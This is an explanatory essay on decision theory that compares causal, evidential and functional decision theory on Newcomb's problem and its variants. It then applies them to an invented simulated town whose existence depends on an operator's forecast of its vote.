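# Choices that settle whether the chooser ever existed: simulated populations, functional decision theory and backward causation

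## How decision theories treat predictors and past events

Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, given what the chooser believes and wants. Most of its problems concern choices with future consequences, but this one concerns people who already exist and learn that their existence depended on a forecast of their choice. Suppose someone can simulate a whole population on a computer, in enough detail that its members think and choose, and she runs the simulation only if she foresees that they will choose a certain way. The members know this, and since they are now weighing the choice, the simulation is evidently already running. Under functional decision theory, they should still choose as if their choice settled whether anyone ever ran them. Defenders of the theory deny that this is a mistake or a claim to change the past, and they base their defense on how they treat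 an older puzzle about a prediction and two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. The predictor has since gone away. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the predictor right 99% of the time and use dollars to represent how much the agent values each outcome.

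| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed everything the act cannot affect. That includes the contents of the opaque box, because the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent chose. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. The table shows the same result without probabilities, because the lower row is better than the upper row in each column. Decision theorists call this dominance.

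Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should judge an act by how good the world is likely to be, given that she does it. Given that she takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

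Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same two figures through different reasoning. It treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function from her situation to her choice. An FDT agent asks which output of that function would have the best results wherever anything computes it. Her brain computes it as she deliberates, and the predictor, if the forecast was any good, computed something equivalent beforehand. So when she supposes that the function yields "one box", she supposes both that she takes one box and that the forecast very probably said she would, which gives an expected $990,000. Supposing that it yields "both boxes" gives an expected $11,000, so she takes one box.

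*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) puts the theories in a common form, in which they differ only in the probability they use. For each possible state of the world s, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome by a probability of s, then adds up the products. In EDT that probability is P(s | act), an ordinary conditional probability. In CDT it is P(s | do(act)). The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act by hand in a model of the world and letting only the act's causal effects change. FDT applies "do" to the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of the act, so everything that depends on that output changes too.

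### Two calculators

"Hangs on" here refers to subjunctive dependence, the relation between two things that would both differ if one function gave a different output. In the cases that matter here, the function is someone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the relation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither sends anything to the other, but anyone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both are computing the same sum. A fault in one calculator, caused by a stray cosmic ray for instance, weakens the connection but doesn't remove it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent corresponds to one calculator, the predictor's model of her to the other, and the 1% error rate to the cosmic ray.

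Subjunctive dependence is wider than causation and narrower than correlation. When a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, the writing depends causally on the calculator, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Whether subjunctive dependence should itself be called causal is a separate dispute. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated but not subjunctively dependent, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

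FDT and EDT disagree when a choice is correlated with something it does not affect. In a case that both 2017 papers use, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse. If she receives the letter and pays, the house is sound and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore favours paying. CDT and FDT both favour refusing, because the presence of termites does not depend on a model of her decision. Her decision procedure affects only whether she receives such letters.

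So under FDT, a choice settles only some of the things it correlates with. In the existence cases, someone who works out a population's choice before deciding whether to run it resembles Newcomb's predictor. A process that tends to produce choosers of one sort, without modelling what they will choose, looks much more like the termites.

### The dispute over the opaque box

Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing even though one-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, a difference that many people think settles the question. Their usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can accept that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still hold that leaving the $1,000 behind is a mistake when the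 time comes to choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor rewards an act, whatever the reasoning behind it. It would be unfair to pay people for using a particular decision theory, but this predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box. That seems right, but a two-boxer can accept it and still point out that the money is already there or already absent. There is also no agreed way to score a decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) lists "what it means for a decision theory to perform well" among the notions the field often leaves implicit, and proposes to measure performance by imagining an intervention that enforces a theory across a whole population.

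The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks the deadlock comes from discussing the predictor too abstractly. He describes predictors that could exist today, which use statistical patterns and are accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, and argues that a participant facing one of these should plainly take both. But he argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness consists in the right kind of processing, the simulated participant is conscious too, and whoever is deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT itself then recommends one box, since choosing one box inside the simulation causes the predictor to fill it. This is an attractive solution for a causal decision theorist, but it depends on the participant's motives. A simulated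 participant who cares only about money she receives herself gains nothing from the original's million, so the causal argument gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

### When the boxes are transparent

In the standard puzzle, the agent does not know what the predictor did, but the members of a running simulation do, or at least seem to, because they exist. Gary Drescher's 2006 variant comes much closer to their position. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

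CDT's calculation is the same as before, except that p is now 1. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. EDT favoured taking one box earlier, but now favours taking both. An agent using ordinary EDT first updates on everything she has observed, and once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. She therefore assigns the two options the same values as CDT does.

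The FDT agent evaluates her procedure's answer to the input "both boxes full". The predictor worked out that answer before filling the boxes, so her expected-utility calculation does not take the full box as given. If she found the million missing, she would take both boxes with probability q, which is close to 1 because she would have every reason to take both.

- If the answer is "one box", then 99 times in 100 she finds the million and takes it. The other time the predictor has erred, the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + q × $10.
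- If the answer is "both boxes", then once in 100 times the predictor errs and she walks off with $1,001,000. In the other 99 she finds the box empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is $10,010 + q × $990.

With q at 1, this comes to $990,010 for one box against $11,000 for both, so she takes one box. Oddly, the $11,000 figure gives 99% of the weight to an empty box, even though she is looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this. Their agent reasons that her current thoughts are the procedure that runs when she sees a full box, and that if it ended in "both boxes", she would most likely never have been shown a full box.

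They give three reasons for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. An agent following CDT or EDT who knew about the game in advance would gladly commit herself to leaving the money, so it seems strange that she should need the commitment. Followers of those theories will also nearly always find the other box empty. Finally, the problem has the same structure as Derek Parfit's case of a driver who is very good at detecting lies and will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if the hitchhiker is going to pay $1,000 once safely in town. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, and most of the same considerations support leaving the $1,000.

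The objection has force because the agent can see the million and knows that leaving the thousand gets her nothing more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone inclined to take both boxes faces an empty box in 99 cases out of 100. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether we judge her choice from her position in front of the full box or from before the predictor acted, and I doubt that we can settle that by arithmetic.

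The existence cases are closely parallel, with finding oneself in a running simulation corresponding to seeing the full box. One large difference is that an agent who would take both boxes still exists to find the million missing, whereas a population that the forecaster expected to choose wrongly is never run and so never exists.

### Policies and updateless choice

A policy is a rule fixed in advance that says what to do in each situation one might meet. The transparent game allows four:

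| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take one | $10,010 |

An updateless chooser picks the policy that looks best on its starting probabilities, still counting possibilities that observation has since ruled out. Here that means following the top row, even with the million in plain view. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of the "updateless decision theory" that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also selects policies, but for simplicity their paper works with single actions.

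Updateless choices still depend on the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who can start a program that will cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she stops it by paying $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that she would pay. If the probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser would pay is 0.0009, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and the program is running. She would pay if the error rate were above one in a thousand.

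### What "acausal" means

People who reason this way often speak of acausal influence, meaning the bearing of a choice on an event that none of the choice's physical effects reach. The term is easily taken to mean more than that. In Newcomb's problem, each physical event comes after its causes. The predictor studies the agent's brain and habits of thought, makes a forecast, and fills the box or leaves it empty. Then the agent deliberates and chooses. The agent's earlier condition helps cause both the forecast and the choice. The simulated population fits the same pattern. Someone makes a forecast and then starts the computer, and the members choose after that.

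Neal notes that Nozick set aside influence backwards in time when he presented the puzzle, and Neal also requires a predictor who belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent does not believe in "retrocausal physics" or suppose that her act sends a signal to the forecast. Nobody in this debate needs to think that an empty box fills up at the moment of choice. The acausal claim is that when the agent deliberates and supposes a different output from her procedure, she should also suppose a different forecast, because the forecast came from a model of that procedure.

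Critics may still feel that an agent who follows functional decision theory is pretending to control something she cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal decision theory (CDT) is in no better position if the world is deterministic. A deterministic CDT agent will perform only one of the acts she is considering, so to choose between them she too has to imagine acts she will not perform. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Pearl gave an account of how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has yet done the same for subjunctive dependence, or given a satisfactory meaning to the supposition that a fixed function had a different output.

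## A simulated town that is run only if its choice is foreseen

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, an online essay, changes the stakes of the transparent game from money to the player's own existence. A wise being called Omega offers the reader two boxes holding $100 each, and she may take both or only Box B. Omega then tells her that a god named Prometheus once sorted through a large set of blueprints for human embryos, created the people he guessed would take only Box B, and filed the other blueprints away. His foresight was very good, though not perfect. The choice has no other consequences, so a reader who takes only Box B gives up $100 for the sake of an existence she already has.

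The example below has the same structure, with a computer operator in place of the god. It was invented for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The set-up

An operator holds the complete code for a simulated town. The code specifies the inhabitants, their surroundings and the rules by which both change, so running it would produce people who think, feel and argue. In year ten, the townspeople must choose together between Pay and Keep. If they Pay, they give up part of what makes their lives good to do some work the operator wants. If they Keep, they give up nothing, and the operator neither punishes them nor switches them off. They know all this and how she decides which towns to run.

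Before year one, the operator studies the code and forecasts the choice without running anything. She starts the town only if she forecasts Pay. She forecasts correctly for 99% of the codes whose inhabitants would Pay and for 99% of those whose inhabitants would Keep.

Life in the town is worth 100 and paying costs 30. A town that she never runs counts as 0, which is disputable because it puts never existing on the same scale as a life. The townspeople's whole process of deciding, including the debate and the vote, counts here as one decision procedure.

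| | Forecast: Pay | Forecast: Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople Pay | 70 | 0 (never run) |
| Townspeople Keep | 100 | 0 (never run) |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes was better by $1,000 in each column. Here, Keep is better in the left column, but the two options tie in the right column because a town the operator never runs has no year ten.

### What the policies are worth

Suppose someone has to pick the town's policy before the operator looks at the code. A policy of paying leads to a running town 99 times in 100, and a policy of keeping leads to one only when the operator makes a mistake:

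- Pay: 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 0 = 69.3
- Keep: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

The transparent game had four policies, because an agent there also needed a rule for what to do if the box was empty. The town has only two, because it makes no choice if the operator never runs it.

The forecaster does not have to be very accurate for paying to be the better choice. If her accuracy is a, paying is worth 70a and keeping is worth 100(1 − a), so paying is better when a is above 100/170, or about 59%. If paying costs c instead of 30, the threshold is 100/(200 − c).

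| Cost of paying | Accuracy above which Pay is the better policy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 30 | 59% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 91% |

By the same formula, if the forecaster is right 99% of the time, Pay remains the better policy until it takes away almost 99 of the 100. A town that chose this way would give up nearly everything that made its life worth having. Aris Katsaris made this point in the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*. He imagined that Prometheus had created only people who would choose a horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. He asked whether people who take one box would still choose the mutilation, and said that he would take the money.

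### What changes once the town exists

In year ten the townspeople are alive and debating, so they know that the operator forecast Pay. Given that forecast, paying leaves them with 70 and keeping leaves them with 100. Under causal decision theory (CDT) they should Keep, because nothing they do now can affect a forecast that the operator made before year one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same answer, for the same reason that it recommended taking both boxes once the agent could see the million. The town's choice is still very good evidence about the forecast for anyone who does not know whether the town is running. If a colleague of the operator learns only that the inhabitants of a certain code would Keep, she should put the chance that the operator ran it at 1%. But a townsperson can infer the forecast from her own existence, so for her EDT compares 70 with 100.

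EDT gives this result because the townspeople first rule out the worlds in which nobody runs them. According to *EDT with updating double counts*, excluding worlds where you do not exist is one kind of updating, and it makes no difference in normal situations. But it changes the decision in the town. If the townspeople use EDT without that step, they compare 69.3 with 1 and Pay.

Functional decision theory (FDT) favours Pay, just as it favoured taking one box when the million was visible. The townspeople ask, in the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's wording, what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were Keep. An operator who had worked through the same reasoning would have foreseen that choice, and 99 times in 100 she would not have run the code. So in year ten the townspeople compare 69.3 for Pay with 1 for Keep, and they hand over 30 even though the operator started running them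 long ago.

### Counting towns and counting codes

Suppose the operator holds 10,000 codes. In 5,000 of them, the inhabitants would Pay, and in the other 5,000 they would Keep. She applies her rule to each code.

| | Codes that would Pay | Codes that would Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Codes she holds | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Towns she runs | 4,950 | 50 |
| Total value | 346,500 | 5,000 |
| Average per running town | 70 | 100 |
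| Average per code | 69.3 | 1 |

Keepers do better among the towns that exist, averaging 100 to the payers' 70, but payers average 69.3 to the keepers' 1 across all the codes that the operator might have run. These averages, shown in the last two rows, don't depend on the mix of codes. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 were paying codes, she would run 990 of them and 90 of the 9,000 keeping ones, and payers would make up about 92% of running towns instead of 99%.

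People who favour Keep have a good reason to look only at running towns, since only their residents ever make the choice. Any such town is 30 better off if it keeps. On this view, the large number of paying towns just reflects which towns the operator chooses to run. A doorman who admits only people in red hats will fill the room with red hats, but that gives no one already inside a reason to buy one. Katsaris reasoned similarly. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there will be about 10,000 people who choose mutilation for each person like him. He thought this was irrelevant to his choice, because he already knew which sort of person he was and cared about that person.

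People who favour Pay object that this judges a policy only by its survivors. Among hitchhikers whom the lie-detecting driver has brought safely to town, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 richer than those who pay. A survey of that group would make refusing look wise, but would leave out everyone the driver abandoned. Yudkowsky and Soares picture the desert piled with the corpses of people inclined to take the extra money. People who favour Pay argue that if the abandoned hitchhikers count, so do the 4,950 keeping codes that the operator never ran.

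The hitchhiker comparison supports Pay less than it first appears to. The people in the desert were alive and then died, so refusing turned out badly for somebody. If the town is never run, no one has lost anything, so a defender of Keep can accept that the hitchhiker should pay while denying that the town should. To resist this, a defender of Pay has to say that the 0 in the table is a loss, or at least that it is worse than 70 in a way that matters to the people choosing.

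Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral way to settle the matter, even though Keep is never worse than Pay in any column of the first table. Keep comes out ahead if one holds the forecast fixed while imagining a different choice, but Pay comes out ahead if one holds fixed the tie between forecast and choice. Since each way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, they prefer to compare decision theories by how much utility agents who follow them tend to get. That proposal is at least clear in Newcomb's problem, because every player exists and has winnings to compare. In the town, one must first decide whether to average over towns or over codes, which was the original disagreement.

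Some philosophers think the two counts don't compete, because judging an act and judging a policy are different questions. On their view, Pay is the better policy, and Keep is the better act for a town that finds itself running. *Coherent Care* attributes this position to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's critique of FDT. The essay argues against it, chiefly on the ground that an agent is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, which this view would break up. Even if the townspeople accept the view, they have only one vote to take in year ten, and they still need to know which judgement should guide it.

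### If the forecast is a trial run

So far the operator has made her forecast by studying the code. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how a predictor represents an agent. They mention a mental model, notes on scratch paper and a computer simulation, and any of these suits their purposes if the prediction reliably matches the decision. The method matters much more for the town, because a computer simulation may bring the townspeople into existence.

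Suppose the operator finds out what the townspeople will do by running the code for ten years and watching the vote. She then stops the trial. If the vote was Pay, she restarts the code from year one and lets this main run continue. Suppose also that she misreads the result once in every 100 trials, which keeps her accuracy at 99%.

If the trial produces the vote by simulating the townspeople's thoughts in full, it presumably contains conscious people. Their vote then causes the main run in the ordinary way, because the operator reads the result on a screen and presses a key. Under CDT, a townsperson who knew she was in the trial and cared about the people in the main run would have a reason to Pay. In the main run, CDT would still favour Keep, though the townspeople may be unable to tell which run they are in.

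The trial also changes what is at stake. Suppose its ten years are worth 10 and the operator stops it after the vote but before anyone has paid. The policy of paying is then worth 10 + 69.3 = 79.3, and the policy of keeping is worth 10 + 1 = 11. The gap is 68.3, the same as without the trial, so an FDT town still pays. But a keeping town now gets its ten years for certain, and its inhabitants would be wrong to think that keeping would mean they had never been run. Even if the main run would contain new people who merely resemble those in the trial, the people in the trial existed whichever way they voted.

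### If the forecast is perfect

Now suppose the operator goes back to studying the code, and her forecasts are always right. She runs all 5,000 paying codes and none of the keeping ones, so the policy of paying is worth 70 and the policy of keeping is worth 0. Paying is clearly better when counted over codes, and there is no longer a rival count over towns, because there are no keeping towns to average.

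CDT still compares 70 with 100, although the 100 belongs to a running town that keeps, which the description of the case now rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central flaw in CDT. Its followers imagine that a predictor they know to be perfect is wrong about the very decision they are making.

If the forecast is perfect, EDT favours Pay, but for a strange reason. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use for EDT, an agent leaves out any act that has probability zero. Given that the town is running and the forecast is perfect, the town has zero probability of choosing Keep, so only Pay remains. If the operator made one mistake in a billion forecasts, Keep would be possible, and EDT would again compare 70 with 100 and favour Keep. It is hard to believe that the right choice for the town depends on such a small difference in the error rate.

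A townsperson who trusted the perfect forecast could also work out, before the debate began, that her town would Pay. Whether a town could try to defeat such a forecast is a question about the past more than about the arithmetic. The case of the fallible operator is more useful for comparing the two counts, because she lets through 50 towns that keep.

### Forecasting a mind without running it

The town's choice therefore settles whether its people ever existed only if the operator can forecast how thinking people would vote without creating those people in the process. Participants in an online discussion of unrun programs (programs that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran them) disagreed about whether this is possible.

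Several of them thought that it plainly is. Someone who has read years of a person's public writing can often say with confidence how that person would respond to a new dilemma. A sceptic objected that the writings exist only because a conscious person wrote them. The reply was that the writer had never faced the dilemma, so no one has run the version of him who does. This is a fair answer for a living author, but it helps the operator less. Her townspeople have written nothing, because nobody has run them. She would have to rely on their code or on records of other towns.

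Another participant offered a simpler case. Suppose that an observer sees a hidden program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. She predicts that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000, without seeing its code or having access to the computer it runs on. She does not seem to be running the program, but a sceptic answered that she is running a model of her own. Both descriptions can be right. A model may be much simpler than the thing it predicts, and this is the important point for the town. A programmer can also learn what a program would do by reading its code instead of running it. For example, a programmer can see that a few lines would launch missiles, and can sometimes prove that a program would never stop.

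The sceptics had a better argument against very detailed analysis. An analyst who works out a program's state at every step gets the same sequence of states as a run would produce, and does much the same computation to get it. One participant imagined a man named Bob who insists that his computer has no interpreter for a programming language, only software that reads a program, determines what it would output if someone ran it, and displays that output. His friend points out that such software is an interpreter. The argument implies that an operator who worked out every thought of every inhabitant "on paper" would have run the town.

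Even so, the operator may be able to forecast the town's choice without running the town. She needs only one answer, Pay or Keep, and might get it without simulating ten years of everyone's experience. If the code gave the town a constitution that obliged it to Pay, and inhabitants who never broke their laws, she could infer the answer from those two facts. She might also compute only the reasoning that decides the vote and leave out the weather, the meals and the friendships. It is much harder to say whether that reasoning would be conscious, because the answer depends on what consciousness requires. If it would be, the operator would have created someone, though perhaps not the townspeople as they would have been in the full simulation.

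Another disagreement was over whether an unrun program can be said to choose anything. One side compared its answer to a far-off digit of pi, which has a definite value even if no one ever calculates it. The other side replied that a calculator nobody switches on never gives the sum of 6 and 9, and that there is only an answer it would give. The town example works even with this more cautious wording. The operator needs only a fact about what the inhabitants of the keeping codes would do, even if those codes never kept anything.

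On the policy sum, the operator's forecast does not need much detail, because Pay is already ahead once her accuracy passes 59%. But a forecast with little detail can fail in another way. Suppose that older populations tend to Pay, and that the operator reaches 70% accuracy by looking only at the average age in the code. Her forecast is then correlated with the vote, but it would be the same if the townspeople reasoned differently, because their average age would not change. An FDT town should therefore treat the forecast as the homeowner treats her termites, and Keep.

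The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* runs into this difficulty. It extends the Prometheus story to evolution, which tends to produce people whose ancestors had children, and asks whether people who take one box should therefore try to have as many children as they can. Commenters objected that natural selection contains no model of anyone's decision. One worked through the case of a predictor that assumes people will choose as their parents did, in a population where 95% do. Anyone who exists knows what her parents did, and her own reasoning played no part in it. Another commenter thought that, if the prize is large enough, a predictor that looks up the most similar earlier player should count just as one that models the player does. Under FDT, this can hold only where the similarity comes from a shared way of deciding.

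To avoid both failures, the operator's forecast must follow the townspeople's reasoning closely enough that a different conclusion would have changed it, but not so closely that making the forecast creates the townspeople. If the town has a simple constitution, many forecasting methods would meet both conditions. If the vote emerges from ten years of quarrels, accidents and changes of heart, very few may. If Neal is right that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the participant's thoughts, no method would meet both conditions at the highest accuracies. Whether any would at 99% is an open question, and the answer may differ from town to town.

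## What it means to suppose that a decision procedure had answered differently

Functional decision theory (FDT) favours Pay because the townspeople compare what happens if their decision procedure yields Pay with what happens if it yields Keep. But the procedure is a fixed function that yields only one of these, so one side of the comparison describes something that could not have happened. Critics think this leaves the theory without definite content. Defenders think people already reason this way fairly well and lack only a formal account of how they do it.

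### Setting the output to Pay and then to Keep

Pearl draws a causal model as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Yudkowsky and Soares add nodes for mathematical facts, including what a decision procedure outputs for a given input. A graph for the town needs five nodes.

| Node | What it records | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
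| Output | What the procedure yields for the input "we are running and must vote" | Nothing else in the graph |
| Forecast | The operator's prediction | Output, and whether she makes an error |
| Run | Whether she starts the town | Forecast |
| Vote | What the townspeople do, if they exist | Run and Output |
| Value | How good the result is | Run and Vote |

To evaluate Pay, a townsperson sets Output to Pay and follows the arrows. The forecast is then Pay with probability 0.99, so the town probably runs, votes to pay and gets 70, which gives Pay an expected value of 0.99 × 70 = 69.3. To evaluate Keep, she sets Output to Keep. The operator then forecasts Pay only by mistake, so the town has a 1% chance of running and getting 100, which gives Keep an expected value of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she would set Vote instead, and no arrow leads from Vote back to Forecast.

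Yudkowsky and Soares first describe a more ambitious operation, which would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if it were true. It could tell us, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define this operation, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph. They call working out such graphs "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. The town's graph was easy to draw only because the example stipulates that the forecast follows the procedure.

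### Supposing that a running town was never run

In the Keep calculation, the town has a 99% chance of never running, but the townsperson doing the calculation can see that it is running. If she added that fact to the model, she would again be comparing 70 with 100.

FDT avoids this result in the same way as in the transparent game. An agent uses her observations to identify which output to set, but not to rule anything out. The verdict depends entirely on this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares include the full box as a known fact in their expression for the agent's choice in that game, but they leave it out of their arithmetic and their general formula.

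The town case is odder than the box case, because a townsperson who supposes that the procedure yields Keep is mostly imagining a situation in which no one chooses anything. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, under FDT, the value of an act sometimes depends only on scenarios in which nobody performs it. Keep is such an act if the forecaster is perfect.

He therefore advises defenders to drop claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. "If the townspeople kept, the operator would never have run them" makes no sense in ordinary English, because people have to exist to keep anything. "If the procedure yielded Keep, the operator would never have run the town" is better, since a function can have a value for an input that never arises.

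### Why the supposition is impossible

Philosophers call a conditional a counterpossible if its "if" part could not have been true. Suppose that the town's procedure, given the input "we are running and must vote", yields Pay. It does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so a conditional that begins "if the procedure had yielded Keep on this input" is a counterpossible. In some possible worlds a cosmic ray corrupts the vote count, or the operator holds the code of a different town whose procedure yields Keep, but in no possible world does this function yield Keep on this input.

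The townspeople can't avoid this problem by asking what would happen if they used a different procedure, one that really does yield Keep. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a theory that takes this approach and rejected it. The operator forecast the output of the actual procedure, so if the townspeople merely imagine using a different one, her forecast stays the same and is no longer connected to their vote. To keep the connection, they must also imagine that everyone who predicted the old procedure predicted it as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original supposition.

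Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of supposing that a decision procedure had answered differently "technical rather than philosophical". They treat the imagined scenarios as scratch work that an agent uses to compare her options, and do not claim that the scenarios are real possibilities. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

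The comparison with mathematicians covers only part of the case. A mathematician working on an open conjecture does not know whether it is true, but a townsperson who has followed the argument for Pay to its end has a very good idea of what her procedure yields. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accept that their agent is almost certain she will take one box. Either one still has to evaluate the option she expects to reject.

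### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, however absurd, until they reach a contradiction. Schwarz argues that FDT fails if its suppositions work this way, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the town's procedure in fact yields Pay, then from "it yields Keep" one can derive that the operator never ran the town, that she did, and that the result was worth a million, so Keep would have no definite value to compare with 69.3.

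MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion by trying to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value.

A defender can answer that the townspeople should trace only the consequences along the arrows of the graph. Schwarz further objects that this conflicts with classical probability, under which everything entailed by a claim with probability 1 also has probability 1. A townsperson who supposes that the procedure yields Keep presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which, together with the definition of the procedure, entails that it yields Pay. She would have to give probability 1 to Keep because she supposed it and to Pay because it follows from things she is certain of, but classical probability doesn't allow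 both.

The decision theorist James Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that his theorem covers FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities after each supposition. This removes some formal support for FDT, but it does not show that the town's calculations are wrong. People with incoherent beliefs about arithmetic still manage to plan, and a theory of how they should plan would help anyone who cannot compute everything.

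Schwarz also asks what happens to the procedure's other outputs. Suppose that in year twelve the same townspeople must decide whether to repair a dam, and that their procedure leads them to repair it. If both decisions come from a single habit of accepting losses for larger benefits, then when they suppose that the procedure yields Keep in year ten, they may no longer be able to assume that they will repair the dam. FDT would then count saving the dam as a benefit of Pay, and would recommend one act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. In the graph, each input has its own output node, so the townspeople could hold the second output fixed. But they could also draw an arrow between the two nodes, and FDT has no rule for deciding which graph is correct.

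### Supposing only that this is the kind of town that keeps

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem, which might be true or false, since some possible agents do choose A. He notes that FDT closely resembles an earlier proposal by Justin Fisher, "Disposition-Based Decision Theory".

The suggestion works well for the town up to a point. Half of the operator's 10,000 codes belong to towns that keep, so it is possible to be such a town. If this town had been one of them, the operator would have read a different code and probably filed it away. The townspeople get 1 for Keep and 69.3 for Pay without imagining any false arithmetic. They also treat the census forecast correctly. If the operator had looked only at the average age in the code, a town with the same average age but different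 decision habits would have received the same forecast.

The suggestion does not deal with the observation that the town is running. Someone who supposes "we are the kind of town that keeps" and adds "and we are running" gets 100, while someone who leaves that out gets 1. FDT has a rule about this, though it is controversial, and a theory of dispositions would need one too.

Supposing that the town's code had been different also gives up some cases that FDT was meant to cover. Suppose the operator never reads this town's code and bases her forecast on a second town, which a stranger wrote independently and which happens to use the same procedure. If the first town's code had been different, the second town would still have voted as it did. The townspeople would therefore treat the forecast as fixed, and Keep. Under FDT they would Pay, because both towns compute one function. Two calculators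 on opposite sides of the globe are connected in the same way, and this connection is hard to preserve without a supposition about the function itself.

### When two systems compute the same function

MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. If the foreigners use the minus sign to mark negative numbers, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different function. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation. In his view, the physical processes do not settle which description is right, so it is indeterminate what an FDT agent should do when someone has simulated her.

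This particular example does little to undermine the townspeople's reasoning. Suppose the operator's model shows 1 for towns that pay and 0 for towns that keep, or the other way round, and she always starts the machine on one signal and files the code on the other. Either way, if the procedure's output were different, the signal and her action would be different too, and the townspeople's calculation comes out the same. Defenders of FDT have similarly replied that anyone who learns what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, and that this is enough.

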